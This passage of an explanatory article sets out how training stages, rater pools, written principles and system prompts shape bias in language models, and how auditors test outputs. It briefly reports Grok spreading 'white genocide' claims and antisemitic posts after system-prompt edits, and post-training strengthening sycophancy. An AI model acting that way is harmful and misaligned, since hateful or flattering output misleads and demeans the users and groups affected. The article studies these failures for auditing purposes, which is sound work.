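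Many products also use a setting called top-p, which keeps the likeliest tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold and discards the rest. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p threshold of 95% in an experiment on variety in answers. With those settings, an 80/20 split between two tokens becomes about 91/9, but an 86/14 split becomes 100/0, because the temperature raises the likelier token above 95% and top-p then discards the other. A small difference in the corpus can therefore determine whether a view ever appears.

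These calculations hold when a single token, such as "yes" or "no", determines the answer. Longer answers are less predictable because the software makes a new choice at every token. If writers express one view in many ways and a less common view in a stock phrase, always choosing the most likely token can produce the less common view.

Anyone who controls the temperature can undo this sharpening because the model's own probabilities stay the same, whereas post-training changes them. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested assistants on prompts where every option should come up equally often, and the assistants gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts, the gap in log-probability between options exceeded 14, which means odds of more than a million to one. At a temperature of 2, the highest that several companies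 accept, the odds would still be about 1,100 to one.

### From paired comparisons to a new set of probabilities

Post-training usually starts with the examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Preference training often follows. From raters' choices between pairs of answers to the same prompt, the developer trains a reward model, typically a language model with a new final layer that gives each answer a single score instead of predicting the next token. The scores, or rewards, follow the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised for ranking things from paired comparisons:

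P(raters prefer A to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Only the gap between the two rewards matters. If 60% of raters prefer answer A, the odds in its favour are 60/40, or 1.5, and the gap is ln 1.5, about 0.41.

The developer then trains the language model to earn high rewards. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out what would happen if that were the only goal. Even with raters split 51 to 49, a model would earn the highest average reward by giving the 51% answer every time. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

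maximise: average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible solution is

new probability of y ∝ starting probability of y × exp(r_y / β)

For two answers, the new odds are the starting odds multiplied by exp(gap/β), which here is 1.5 to the power 1/β. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and β is 1, A's odds become 1.5, so A makes up 60% of outputs, the same as the share of raters who prefer it. If β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so A makes up 98%. The next table gives the results for other starting points, always with 60% of raters preferring A.

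| Share of A in the starting model | Share of A when β = 1 | Share of A when β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 37% |
| 20% | 27% | 94% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 80% | 86% | 99.6% |

When β is high, outputs depend mostly on the corpus, and an answer that most raters prefer can remain rare. A low β lets a modest majority of raters overturn a pattern in the corpus, but it also suppresses the answers that other raters prefer. Xiao and colleagues conclude that outputs match the raters' shares only when β is 1 and the starting odds are even. They use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the minority's preference has almost no influence on the outputs.

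The calculation assumes that there are only two possible answers, that the reward model has learned the 60% exactly, that training reaches the optimum, and that the product samples at a temperature of 1. Developers often stop training earlier, which weakens the effect. With even starting odds, β and the temperature work in the same way, so a user would need a temperature of 10 to undo a β of 0.1.

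Xiao and colleagues tested their argument on two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. When they sampled pairs of answers, the starting model usually gave one a vastly higher probability than the other, perhaps because longer answers are less probable. This supports their argument less than it appears to, because each opinion can be expressed in many different paragraphs, so the odds between two particular paragraphs are a poor guide to the odds between two opinions.

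A more serious problem is that the reward model gives each answer a single score for everybody. A 60/40 split may mean that all raters find the answers almost equally good, or that 40% of them firmly prefer B. The formula treats both cases alike, and with a β of 0.1 that 40% would see their preferred answer about one time in sixty.

### Who the raters are and what they reward

The 60% in this example is a share of the people the developer hired, not of users or the public. In 2022 OpenAI reported that the raters behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, were about 40 contractors. Among the 19 who answered a survey, Filipinos and Bangladeshis each outnumbered Americans. But outsiders can see little about who annotates most preference data, as *Rejected Dialects* (2025), which reports reward-model bias against African American Language, notes.

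Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues built the PRISM dataset in 2024 to show who the raters were. They asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to language models and rate the answers, and recorded each person's background with the ratings. Those models are now obsolete, but researchers still use PRISM's questions because many concern values and disputed subjects.

Auditors can also test reward models directly, since these models score any answer an auditor writes. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) had seven open reward models score the options in 493 American survey questions, then turned the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but the order of the groups, from best to worst matched, was similar across models (average rank correlation 0.67). The models came closest to people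 from the American South with less formal education, and people earning under $30,000 also ranked high, contrary to some critics' expectation that models reflect wealthy graduates.

The method may explain part of this. If a reward model's scores barely differ between options, the percentages come out nearly equal and most resemble those of whichever groups are most evenly divided. The consistent order therefore shows that the seven models share a pattern, but it is weaker evidence that they favour poorer Southerners. The models, all from 2023, differed from one another on tests of stereotypes.

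*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a matched-prompt test of a more recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. The model scored identical answers twice, with only the demographic marker in the prompt changed, and gave systematically higher scores when the marker was white or male. This apparent favouritism would not by itself affect training, because a bonus that is the same for every answer to a prompt cancels when the formula rescales the probabilities for that prompt.

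In the same test, the reward model also gave higher scores to answers tailored to the prompt it was scoring. Training on those scores would therefore teach a language model to write different answers for different groups, even where the group should make no difference.

Raters may also reward an answer for sounding familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this "typicality bias". They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and found that raters tended to call an answer more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability. They express the reward as the answer's real usefulness plus a bonus for typicality, apart from random error:

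r_y = usefulness of y + α × log(starting probability of y)

The estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. For answers of equal usefulness, the optimum then becomes

new probability of y ∝ (starting probability of y)^(1 + α/β)

This is the temperature formula again, with a temperature below 1. If α is 0.57 and β is 1, an 80/20 split becomes about 90/10. If β is 0.1, the rarer answer appears about once in 11,000 answers. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from average probabilities per token and from helpfulness ratings, which have their own scale. Familiar prose may also be clearer, in which case raters were rewarding a real merit. Hiring more raters of the same kind would not solve the problem, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that the effect persists as preference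 data grows.

Even a perfectly representative panel would leave some bias in place. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Meta's Llama with those built on Google's Gemma. The two groups gave high scores to words expressing different values. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same preference data, and they traced it to the probabilities in the pretrained models.

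### Written principles and system prompts

Developers also write down how they want a model to behave. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model compares two answers against a written principle, and its choice replaces the human rater's in the steps above. One sentence can then determine the outcome of many thousands of comparisons. Anthropic's 2023 constitution drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, among other texts, and one of its principles was to choose the answer least likely to offend a non-Western audience. Under the much longer version of January 2026, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues by default, and be wary of flattening the world's diversity.

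The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec contains a rule that bears directly on matched-prompt tests: if the assistant answers a question about one demographic group, it should generally answer the same question about another group in a similar way. The assistant should also describe significant views fairly, particularly those supported by reliable sources. Favouring reliable sources is a sensible guard against misinformation, but it can put a community at a disadvantage if few recognised publications have recorded its knowledge.

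Such documents are good evidence of what a developer intended but poor evidence of what the model does. In Saliou's August 2026 test, ChatGPT and Claude both gave unequal answers about nationalities, although their developers had published principles that call for fairness. An auditor can judge a model's outputs against these principles, but still has to test the model.

Tests do show one change that fits these principles. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared base models with their versions trained to follow instructions, using politicians' social media posts. The share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. The paper suggests that developers may have been aiming for political neutrality. However, the percentages don't distinguish neutral answers that explain several positions from those that avoid them all.

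Editing the system prompt can change a model's behaviour much faster than retraining can. In February 2025, users found that the system prompt for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it.

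On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when X users asked it about unrelated subjects, including sport. xAI attributed this to an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt, which told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company then began publishing its system prompts.

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". A few days earlier, xAI had added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI later blamed an update to code that fed instructions to the bot and said the underlying model had not changed. According to xAI, the instructions were to be blunt, not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. The update was live for 16 hours, during which Grok echoed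 extremist posts by users.

The Grok cases are strong evidence that a few sentences of instructions can slant a product's answers without any retraining. The behaviour appeared soon after the instructions changed and largely stopped when xAI reversed the changes. But the account of what happened inside xAI is the company's own. Another company's model might also have responded differently to the same instructions, because post-training influences how readily a model follows them.

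Google attributed its August 2026 answers to a safety flag on the word "alone", which would also place that failure in the product's own layers. But the searches about the Algerian and the Briton both contained that word, so some other part of the system must have responded to the nationality.

### Which stage causes the bias

To separate the stages, researchers need models whose developers have released intermediate versions, called checkpoints. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied more than 780 checkpoints, mostly of open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They used pairs of sentences that differ in one description, such as one calling Italians lazy and another calling them diligent. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability,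 so 50% means no overall preference.

In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the score rose most sharply during the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was learning basic language skills. It then changed little, even in post-training. The model also more strongly preferred stereotypes whose words occurred together more often in the corpus. That correlation appeared within the first 2,000 training steps and lasted.

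Yahia and colleagues also tested cause more directly by comparing 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data. Removing Reddit from one corpus brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but moved the two race scores in opposite directions. A quality filter that kept the top tenth of documents raised the score on one benchmark by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 points for another.

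Some of these differences may be due to chance. When Yahia and colleagues compared ten smaller models that differed only in the random numbers used in training, the overall score on the same benchmark varied by 3.9 points and the score for physical appearance by 19.4. An auditor who finds a gap of a few points between two corpora needs to train several models on each before attributing the gap to the data.

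The evidence from Yahia and colleagues suggests that ordinary post-training leaves these associations in the model. It does not establish their broader conclusion that effective debiasing requires changes during pretraining, because they did not test post-training designed to remove the stereotypes. They also measured the probabilities of prewritten sentences, and an assistant may give "lazy" a higher probability than other words without ever calling Italians lazy in an answer.

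In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two older models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, three times for each combination. They scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. Fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral gave the same result.

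This is the best evidence that pretraining causes bias, though most of the biases it covers are not social, and OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in data. Fine-tuning also mattered more than the conclusion suggests. On a measure of whether believable conclusions make an argument seem valid, which runs from −1 to 1, both base models scored close to zero. After each was fine-tuned on its original data, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. Pretraining may have determined how each model would respond to fine-tuning, but the bias became visible only afterwards.

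*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that base models contained only a faint trace of the internal pattern that drives sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user) and related biases. Post-training made this pattern three to five times stronger.

Post-training has a clearer effect on the opinions a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on each of two public datasets and asked them 550 questions adapted from PRISM. On immigration, training one small Llama model on WildChat, which contains real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, raised its share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points. Training the same model on Alpaca, which contains artificial task instructions, barely changed neutrality but raised support for immigration by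 15 points. Only the dataset differed, so it must have caused the contrast, apart from chance variation between runs. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat taught neutrality because the OpenAI model that wrote its answers tended to avoid taking sides. One company's choices can therefore pass to another company's model through the training examples.

Preference training usually had less influence in these experiments. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the preferred and rejected answers in a standard dataset often express nearly the same values, so the comparisons provide little signal for changing the model's stances. When they created pairs that differed in values, preference training did change those stances. With the standard data, the SimPO algorithm raised support on climate change by 27 points and DPO raised it by one, so their description of the changes from that data as minimal is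 too strong.

The findings on stereotypes and opinions are compatible because the stereotype tests measure associations, while the opinion tests measure what a model writes when asked for its view. Other work suggests that post-training strengthens or softens a political position more often than it reverses one. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found that the checkpoints of OLMo 3 leaned in the same direction on eight policy issues. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 1.7 to 1 in the model's pretraining data and by 6.3 to 1 in its fine-tuning data, although a smaller share of the fine-tuning data was political.

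Across the eight issues, the positions in OLMo 3's training data correlated with the model's own at 0.91 or more at every stage. Ceron and colleagues warn that this doesn't establish that the data caused the model's positions. The four pretraining corpora they examined also correlated with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model could match a corpus it had never seen almost as closely as its own. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) found that instruction tuning had a small or moderate effect on most questions but reversed the bias of two Llama models on stay-at-home parenting.

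There is stronger evidence that post-training causes the loss of variety in models' answers. Karouzos and colleagues studied three versions of Olmo 3 that start from the same base model. Think is trained to reason at length before answering, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero skips both fine-tuning and preference training. The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

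| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Here, imitating examples reduced variety more than preference training did, although the theory above would lead an auditor to blame preference training. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think lost variety early because its examples came from only two other models. The comparison with Instruct is imperfect, because Instruct's fine-tuning began from the already fine-tuned Think model. On PRISM's questions, Think lost 78% of the base model's variety.

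Reinforcement learning did less harm than the formula predicts. The developer used no penalty for moving away from the starting model (β = 0) for Think and then for Instruct, yet this stage changed the average by only 4 or 5 points. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why a very small β can push a model towards a few answers when the reward only marks them right or wrong. This stage did remove 37% of the base model's variety from Instruct on a set of school mathematics problems, where one way of solving a problem often dominates. But a reward for correct mathematics does little to favour one opinion over another on open questions.

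These results come from one family of models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that the training stage with the largest loss of variety differs between families, and that some models produce more varied output than the human data they should match.

The most complete trace from training examples to output concerns a harmless pattern in fiction. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno investigated why language models so often write stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse. They traced the pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. An auditor could look for the source of a recurring stereotype in the same way if the developer had released that data.

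## Testing outputs for stereotypes and unequal treatment

An auditor has to show that the finished model produces a stereotype before looking for its source. Much of the evidence on training stages comes from the probabilities that models assign to prewritten sentences, whereas tests of outputs examine what the model writes or decides. Matched-prompt tests suit tasks in which the model judges a person. For free writing, the auditor can use an open-ended test, collecting thousands of answers and counting which traits the model gives to which groups.

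### What a near-perfect score on BBQ means

Developers have often relied on multiple-choice tests instead. The best known is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Alicia Parrish and colleagues at New York University released in 2021. In one question, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book a ride, and the model has to identify which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The passage doesn't include this fact, so the correct answer is that there is not enough information. A second version adds it, and the model has to use it even when it contradicts the stereotype.

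*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne et al., 2026) cites a BBQ score of 99.7% for a Claude Opus model. Scores this high can't distinguish good models from better ones, and BBQ measures a narrow skill. It lists the safe answer among the options, so a model can do well by recognising the type of question and choosing "not enough information" whenever the passage doesn't give the answer. A request for a story about a Jewish character, or for advice about a flatmate, comes with no such option. The BBQ questions have also been public for five years, long enough to enter training corpora. *StereoTales* also tested Claude Opus 4.6, whose stories contained 38 associations that a panel considered harmful, the most of the three Anthropic models tested.

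### Running a matched-prompt test

The auditor first chooses a marker for each group. The prompt can state the group outright ("I am a woman"), but developers may have trained the model to be especially careful with such statements. A first name is less conspicuous, but it also hints at age and social class, so a good test uses many names for each group. Dialect and accent reveal a group without naming it, but they change the wording or sound of the whole prompt, so the prompts being compared are less closely matched.

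When a test changes a person's gender, everything else in the prompt should stay the same. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, used 11,270 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of male or female narrator and male or female other party. Four language models then judged whether the narrator was at fault. In a manual check of 50 rewrites, the other party's gender was shown as intended in all of them, but the narrator's in only 92%. Such errors would make the narrator's gender appear to affect the verdicts slightly less than it does.

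The auditor also has to repeat identical prompts, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Sharma and colleagues ran each version of 150 posts five times. GPT-5 mini's verdicts matched its own majority verdict 90 to 93% of the time, which implies that two runs of one prompt would disagree in roughly 7 to 18% of cases. In the main experiment, changing a gender changed GPT-5 mini's verdict in 10.7% of comparisons, so many of those changes may have been random.

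Random changes should go in both directions equally often, so McNemar's test ignores the pairs with identical verdicts and checks whether the others split more unevenly than coin tosses would. In an invented example, an auditor runs 200 pairs and gets different verdicts in 20, of which 15 are harsher on group A and five on group B. Twenty coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 4% of the time, which is just under the usual 5% threshold. GPT-5 mini's changes split 3,502 to 1,326 in women's favour, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

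The 5% threshold misleads when an auditor makes many comparisons. Testing 20 groups on ten traits means 200 tests, and about ten of them will look significant even if the model treats everyone alike. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00025 here and can hide real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the *m* results from the smallest p-value to the largest, finds the last rank *k* that satisfies the following condition, and accepts every result up to that rank:

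pₖ ≤ (k / m) × 0.05

This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to 5% if the tests are independent or related in certain ways. For individual pairs of traits, Le Jeune and colleagues use a stricter variant, Benjamini–Yekutieli, because it works however the tests are related.

A significant difference between groups may not be harmful. A model that recommends fewer interviews for one group clearly disadvantages its members, but when a model describes a group differently, someone has to judge whether the description demeans anyone, and the answer can depend on who is judging.

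### How models judge men and women

The verdicts on the Reddit quarrels favoured women in all four models, as the next table shows. Its last two columns give the factor by which the odds of blaming the narrator change.

| Model | Verdicts that changed with gender | Share of changes favouring women | Odds of blame, woman as narrator | Odds of blame, woman as other party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 6.3% | 64% | × 0.74 | × 3.5 |
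| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 73% | × 0.65 | × 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.2% | 73% | × 0.48 | × 8.1 |
| Qwen-32B | 19.1% | 64% | × 0.91 | × 2.7 |

The models' verdicts were somewhat more lenient when the narrator was a woman, and much harsher when the narrator's conduct affected a woman. In one post, the narrator had refused to move near a partner's university because the degree seemed unlikely to justify the rent and debt. All four models' verdicts favoured the narrator when both partners were men, but three blamed him when his partner was a woman.

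Odds ratios make these effects look larger than they are in practice. Multiplying the odds by 9.2 raises a 50% chance of blame to 90%, but a 1% chance to only 8.5%. Changes in women's favour exceeded changes against them by between 1.7% and 5.2% of comparisons. Sharma and colleagues kept only posts on which at least 70% of the forum's voters agreed, so gender may matter more in quarrels without a clear culprit.

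Their result helps to explain an earlier finding by Si, Wang and colleagues (2026). *Harsher on Male?* introduced GAMA-Bench, 1,298 scenarios in which the user admits to unreasonable behaviour, such as diverting money from a shared project. Each scenario has two versions, one with a male user and one with a female user. In conflicts between couples, the ten models put the full blame on men about 23 percentage points more often than on women, with gaps from 7.5 points for Kimi-2.5 to 37.4 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro. Men also received about 3.3 more punitive words per answer, while women received more empathy.

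However, changing the user from a woman to a man in those scenarios also changed the partner from a man to a woman. In public conflicts, where the other person had no stated gender, the gap in full blame was only about six points. The kinds of conflict may explain part of the difference between 23 and six points, but given the Reddit results, the partner's gender probably explains much of it.

The scoring in GAMA-Bench is also weak because Gemini 3 Pro, one of the ten models, rated all the answers. An answer to a man will often mention his girlfriend, which reveals which version is being rated, so any bias in Gemini would have affected the result. Popular AI (2026), in *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?*, summarises two other studies with smaller or mixed effects. One found that models gave men 0.16 points more fault on a scale from 0 to 7. In the other, three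 of ten models showed no variation in the relevant conditions.

The direction of the bias is fairly well established for questions of blame, but its size depends heavily on the model and the test. This bias doesn't show that models favour women in general. Psychologists have long found that people rate women as warmer and kinder than men, and men as more competent, and a model could do the same.

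### Dialect and accent

Tests of dialect began with the matched guise technique from linguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted it to language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). They gave models texts in African American English or Standard American English and asked for predictions about the writers. Some pairs of texts had the same meaning, while others also differed in content, as real tweets do.

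Hofmann and colleagues tested models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, all now obsolete, with prompts that never mentioned race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, they convicted 68.7% of these speakers, compared with 62.1% of speakers of the standard variety, and chose the death penalty for 27.7%, compared with 22.8%. When asked about Black people directly, the more recent models gave much more favourable descriptions, so a test that named the group would have missed the problem.

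A comparison of these two dialects can't show whether the models are reacting to race or prestige, because African American English is both associated with Black speakers and low in prestige. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University therefore added two varieties from Nigeria, as they explained to Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*. Speakers of Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin are of the same race, but Nigerian Standard English has more prestige. If a model penalised only Pidgin and African American English, prestige would be the more likely explanation. Low ratings for both Nigerian varieties would point to race or nationality.

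According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), Abdullah and Orji wrote 260 groups of sentences, with the same meaning within each group, and used them to test ten models whose weights anyone can download. The models judged the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. The experiment produced more than half a million scores of how strongly a model associated the writer with adjectives such as "reliable" or "shady", with at least 16 scores for each sentence in each setting from each model.

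The study found that models associate different dialects with different stereotypes. Orji argues that any difference must come from the dialect, because the sentences mean the same thing in each one. This is true, but a dialect can affect a model in several ways. A model trained on little Pidgin may misinterpret a sentence, or treat unfamiliar spelling as a sign of carelessness. Asking each model to paraphrase the sentences would show whether it had interpreted them correctly.

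A chatbot that understands a user poorly is less able to help them. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, a 2025 audit of Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, found that the assistant gave lower-quality responses to prompts in minoritised dialects of English, and that typing errors made the gap worse. The audit provides evidence of unequal service in a real product, which scores for adjectives cannot provide.

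Speech also reveals a speaker's accent, and tests for accent bias have had mixed results. *VIBE* (2026) tested speech models with real recordings and open-ended tasks. In a second set of recordings, from 24 speakers, accent affected the answers most when the models gave advice (8.25 on the paper's scale) and least when they reviewed job candidates (1.97). The models' ranking from most to least biased was similar in both sets (correlation 0.76), so it probably reflects the models more than the particular speakers.

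A model can be equally polite to speakers with different accents but give some of them less helpful answers. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), 88% of comparisons of respectfulness ended in a tie, but LFM2-Audio's average helpfulness scores for a Southern British and an Eastern European accent differed by 0.59 points. For Qwen3-Omni, the largest gap between any two accents was 0.14. Yet when a language model picked the best and worst answers from 238 groups, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) also found nine models fairly robust to the speaker's demographic group, but highly sensitive to the language and to the order of the answer options. An auditor who doesn't shuffle the options could therefore easily mistake an effect of order for one of accent.

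### From hidden associations to hiring decisions

The Dalhousie scores come from probabilities, and Abdullah points out that ordinary tests of a model's answers would not detect this kind of bias. Other researchers look for hidden associations with versions of the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words and their reaction times show which pairings come easily. Messi Lee and Calvin Lai adapted the test for reasoning models in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2026), counting reasoning tokens instead of measuring time. Models such as OpenAI's o3-mini used more tokens when they had to pair groups with words that went against a stereotype. This suggests that the models process stereotypical pairings more easily, but it doesn't show that anyone receives a worse answer.

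The LLM Word Association Test asks a model to assign each word in a list to one of two groups. Its score is the share of stereotypical choices for one category of words, plus the share for the other, minus 1. For example, if a model assigned nine of ten career words to men and eight of ten family words to women, its score would be 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. A model with no preference would score about zero. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared scores on this test with and without reasoning and found that reasoning selectively reduced the bias. A model can therefore do more reasoning on a counter-stereotypical pairing and still give a less biased answer.

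Testing how systems rank job applicants can show whether such associations affect people's chances of being hired. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan at the University of Washington tested systems that rank CVs by their similarity to a job description, changing only the names on the CVs. The systems significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests, and names associated with women in 11%.

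Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks got the opposite result in 2025, when they asked chat models to decide whom to interview. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the top tenth of candidates, the models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Interview rates differed by up to 12%.

Both findings can be right. A similarity ranking involves no instructions about fairness, while developers train chat models to avoid discrimination and may overcorrect. An employer therefore can't rely on an audit of a different system, or even of the same model with a shorter prompt.

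### What models write when they choose the details

*StereoTales* (May 2026) drew its stereotypes from stories written by the models it tested. Le Jeune and colleagues combined 79 traits, such as "Jewish", "retired" or "rural", with 36 situations, such as playing golf or fixing a computer, to make 2,844 prompts. Each prompt gave the main character one trait and asked for a story that revealed others, including education, religion and employment. Native speakers translated the material by hand, and 23 models from ten companies wrote a story of about 200 words for every prompt in each of ten languages, about 650,000 stories in total.

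Three smaller models then labelled the character's traits in each story, leaving a trait blank if they disagreed or found no evidence. When Le Jeune and colleagues checked 30 stories in English and French, the models' labels contradicted their own for 4.8% of traits. The rate was 13.3% for profession, which appears in many of the harmful associations.

The main measure is lift, where *a* is the trait in the prompt and *b* is a trait that the model added:

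lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

Suppose a model writes 360 stories about women, 360 about men and 360 about non-binary people. It gives administrative jobs to 36 of the women, nine of the men and nine of the non-binary characters (invented numbers). The share with administrative jobs is 10% among women and 5% across all the stories (54 out of 1,080), so the lift for women is 10/5 = 2.

Le Jeune and colleagues kept associations that had a lift of at least 2 and passed their significance tests. This threshold is strict enough to miss some strong gender stereotypes. In the example, women got administrative jobs four times as often as the other characters, but the lift was only 2 because the women's stories also raised the overall share of characters with such jobs. Common traits can hardly reach the threshold. If half of all characters are women, the lift from "administrative job" to "woman" reaches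 2 only if every character with an administrative job is a woman.

It found 1,580 different associations. A panel of 247 UK residents rated whether each one reinforced a harmful stereotype, with about eight people rating each association. Le Jeune and colleagues counted an association as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5. Every model produced harmful associations by that standard, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, alongside about 200 benign ones. The table lists some of the associations the panel rated as harmful.

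| Trait in the prompt | Trait the model added | Models (of 23) | Did most raters think it common in real life? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | Works in the arts | 23 | Yes |
| Low income | Basic education | 23 | Yes |
| Poor health | Disability | 23 | Yes |
| Christian | Basic education | 12 | Yes |
| Works in business, finance or law | Jewish | 12 | No |
| Woman | Administrative job | 3 | Yes |
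| Basic education | Muslim | 1 | No |

Many harmful associations recur across companies. *StereoTales* reports in its main text that 25% of them appeared in at least half of the models, but an appendix gives 20%. Google's models had 35 to 45 harmful associations each, Alibaba's 33 to 44, OpenAI's 22 to 33, Anthropic's 21 to 38 and Mistral's 27 to 28. The study included too few models per company to test these differences. Models with higher scores on a public leaderboard had slightly more harmful associations (a correlation of 0.48 across 21 models), so general progress shows no sign of removing them.

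Le Jeune and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from shared pretraining data and similar post-training. That fits the evidence that models learn many associations in pretraining, but *StereoTales* didn't examine training data. Benign associations overlapped even more, as one would expect if the models had all learned some of the same facts about the world.

The harmful associations also varied with the language of the prompt. In a separate analysis without the lift threshold, about half of each model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two languages. English stories linked Latin American immigrants with little education, while French, Italian and Dutch stories shared many associations. Some associations appeared in all ten languages, including the link between women and administrative jobs, which the lift threshold tends to exclude.

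The figure of one half probably overstates how local the stereotypes are. Each model wrote only 36 stories per trait in each language, so a moderate association could be present in all ten languages but reach statistical significance in only two. In a more direct test of the effect of language, Le Jeune and colleagues listed the main protected minorities for each language in advance and found that harmful associations about them were generally more frequent in that language than in others. An audit in English alone is therefore a poor guide to how a product behaves in Hindi or Arabic.

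Changing the instructions had a smaller effect. Le Jeune and colleagues used 3,555 prompts to compare the ordinary wording with a request to focus on "fairness and objectivity" and an instruction not to rely on stereotypes. They counted associations that appeared in at least two models.

| Instruction | All associations | Harmful associations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 393 | 94 |
| Focus on fairness and objectivity | 379 | 94 |
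| Do not rely on stereotypes | 327 | 81 |

Asking for fairness made no measurable difference. Forbidding stereotypes reduced the total by 17%, which was clearly significant, and the harmful associations by 14%, which was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.12). Forbidding stereotypes may well help, but most of the harmful associations remained.

Most of the team, including the first author, work for Giskard AI, a company that tests AI systems and stands to gain if older benchmarks look inadequate. The team published the stories, ratings and code, so others can check the counts or have a different panel rate the same associations.

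A different panel could change the results considerably, because nine in ten of the raters were white and all lived in one country. They may have missed insults that people in India or Ukraine would recognise at once. Replacing the panel with models would be no better. The 23 models' ratings correlated with the panel's at 0.62, but the models rated stereotypes about age, religion, income and education as less harmful than the panel did.

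### When an association is true

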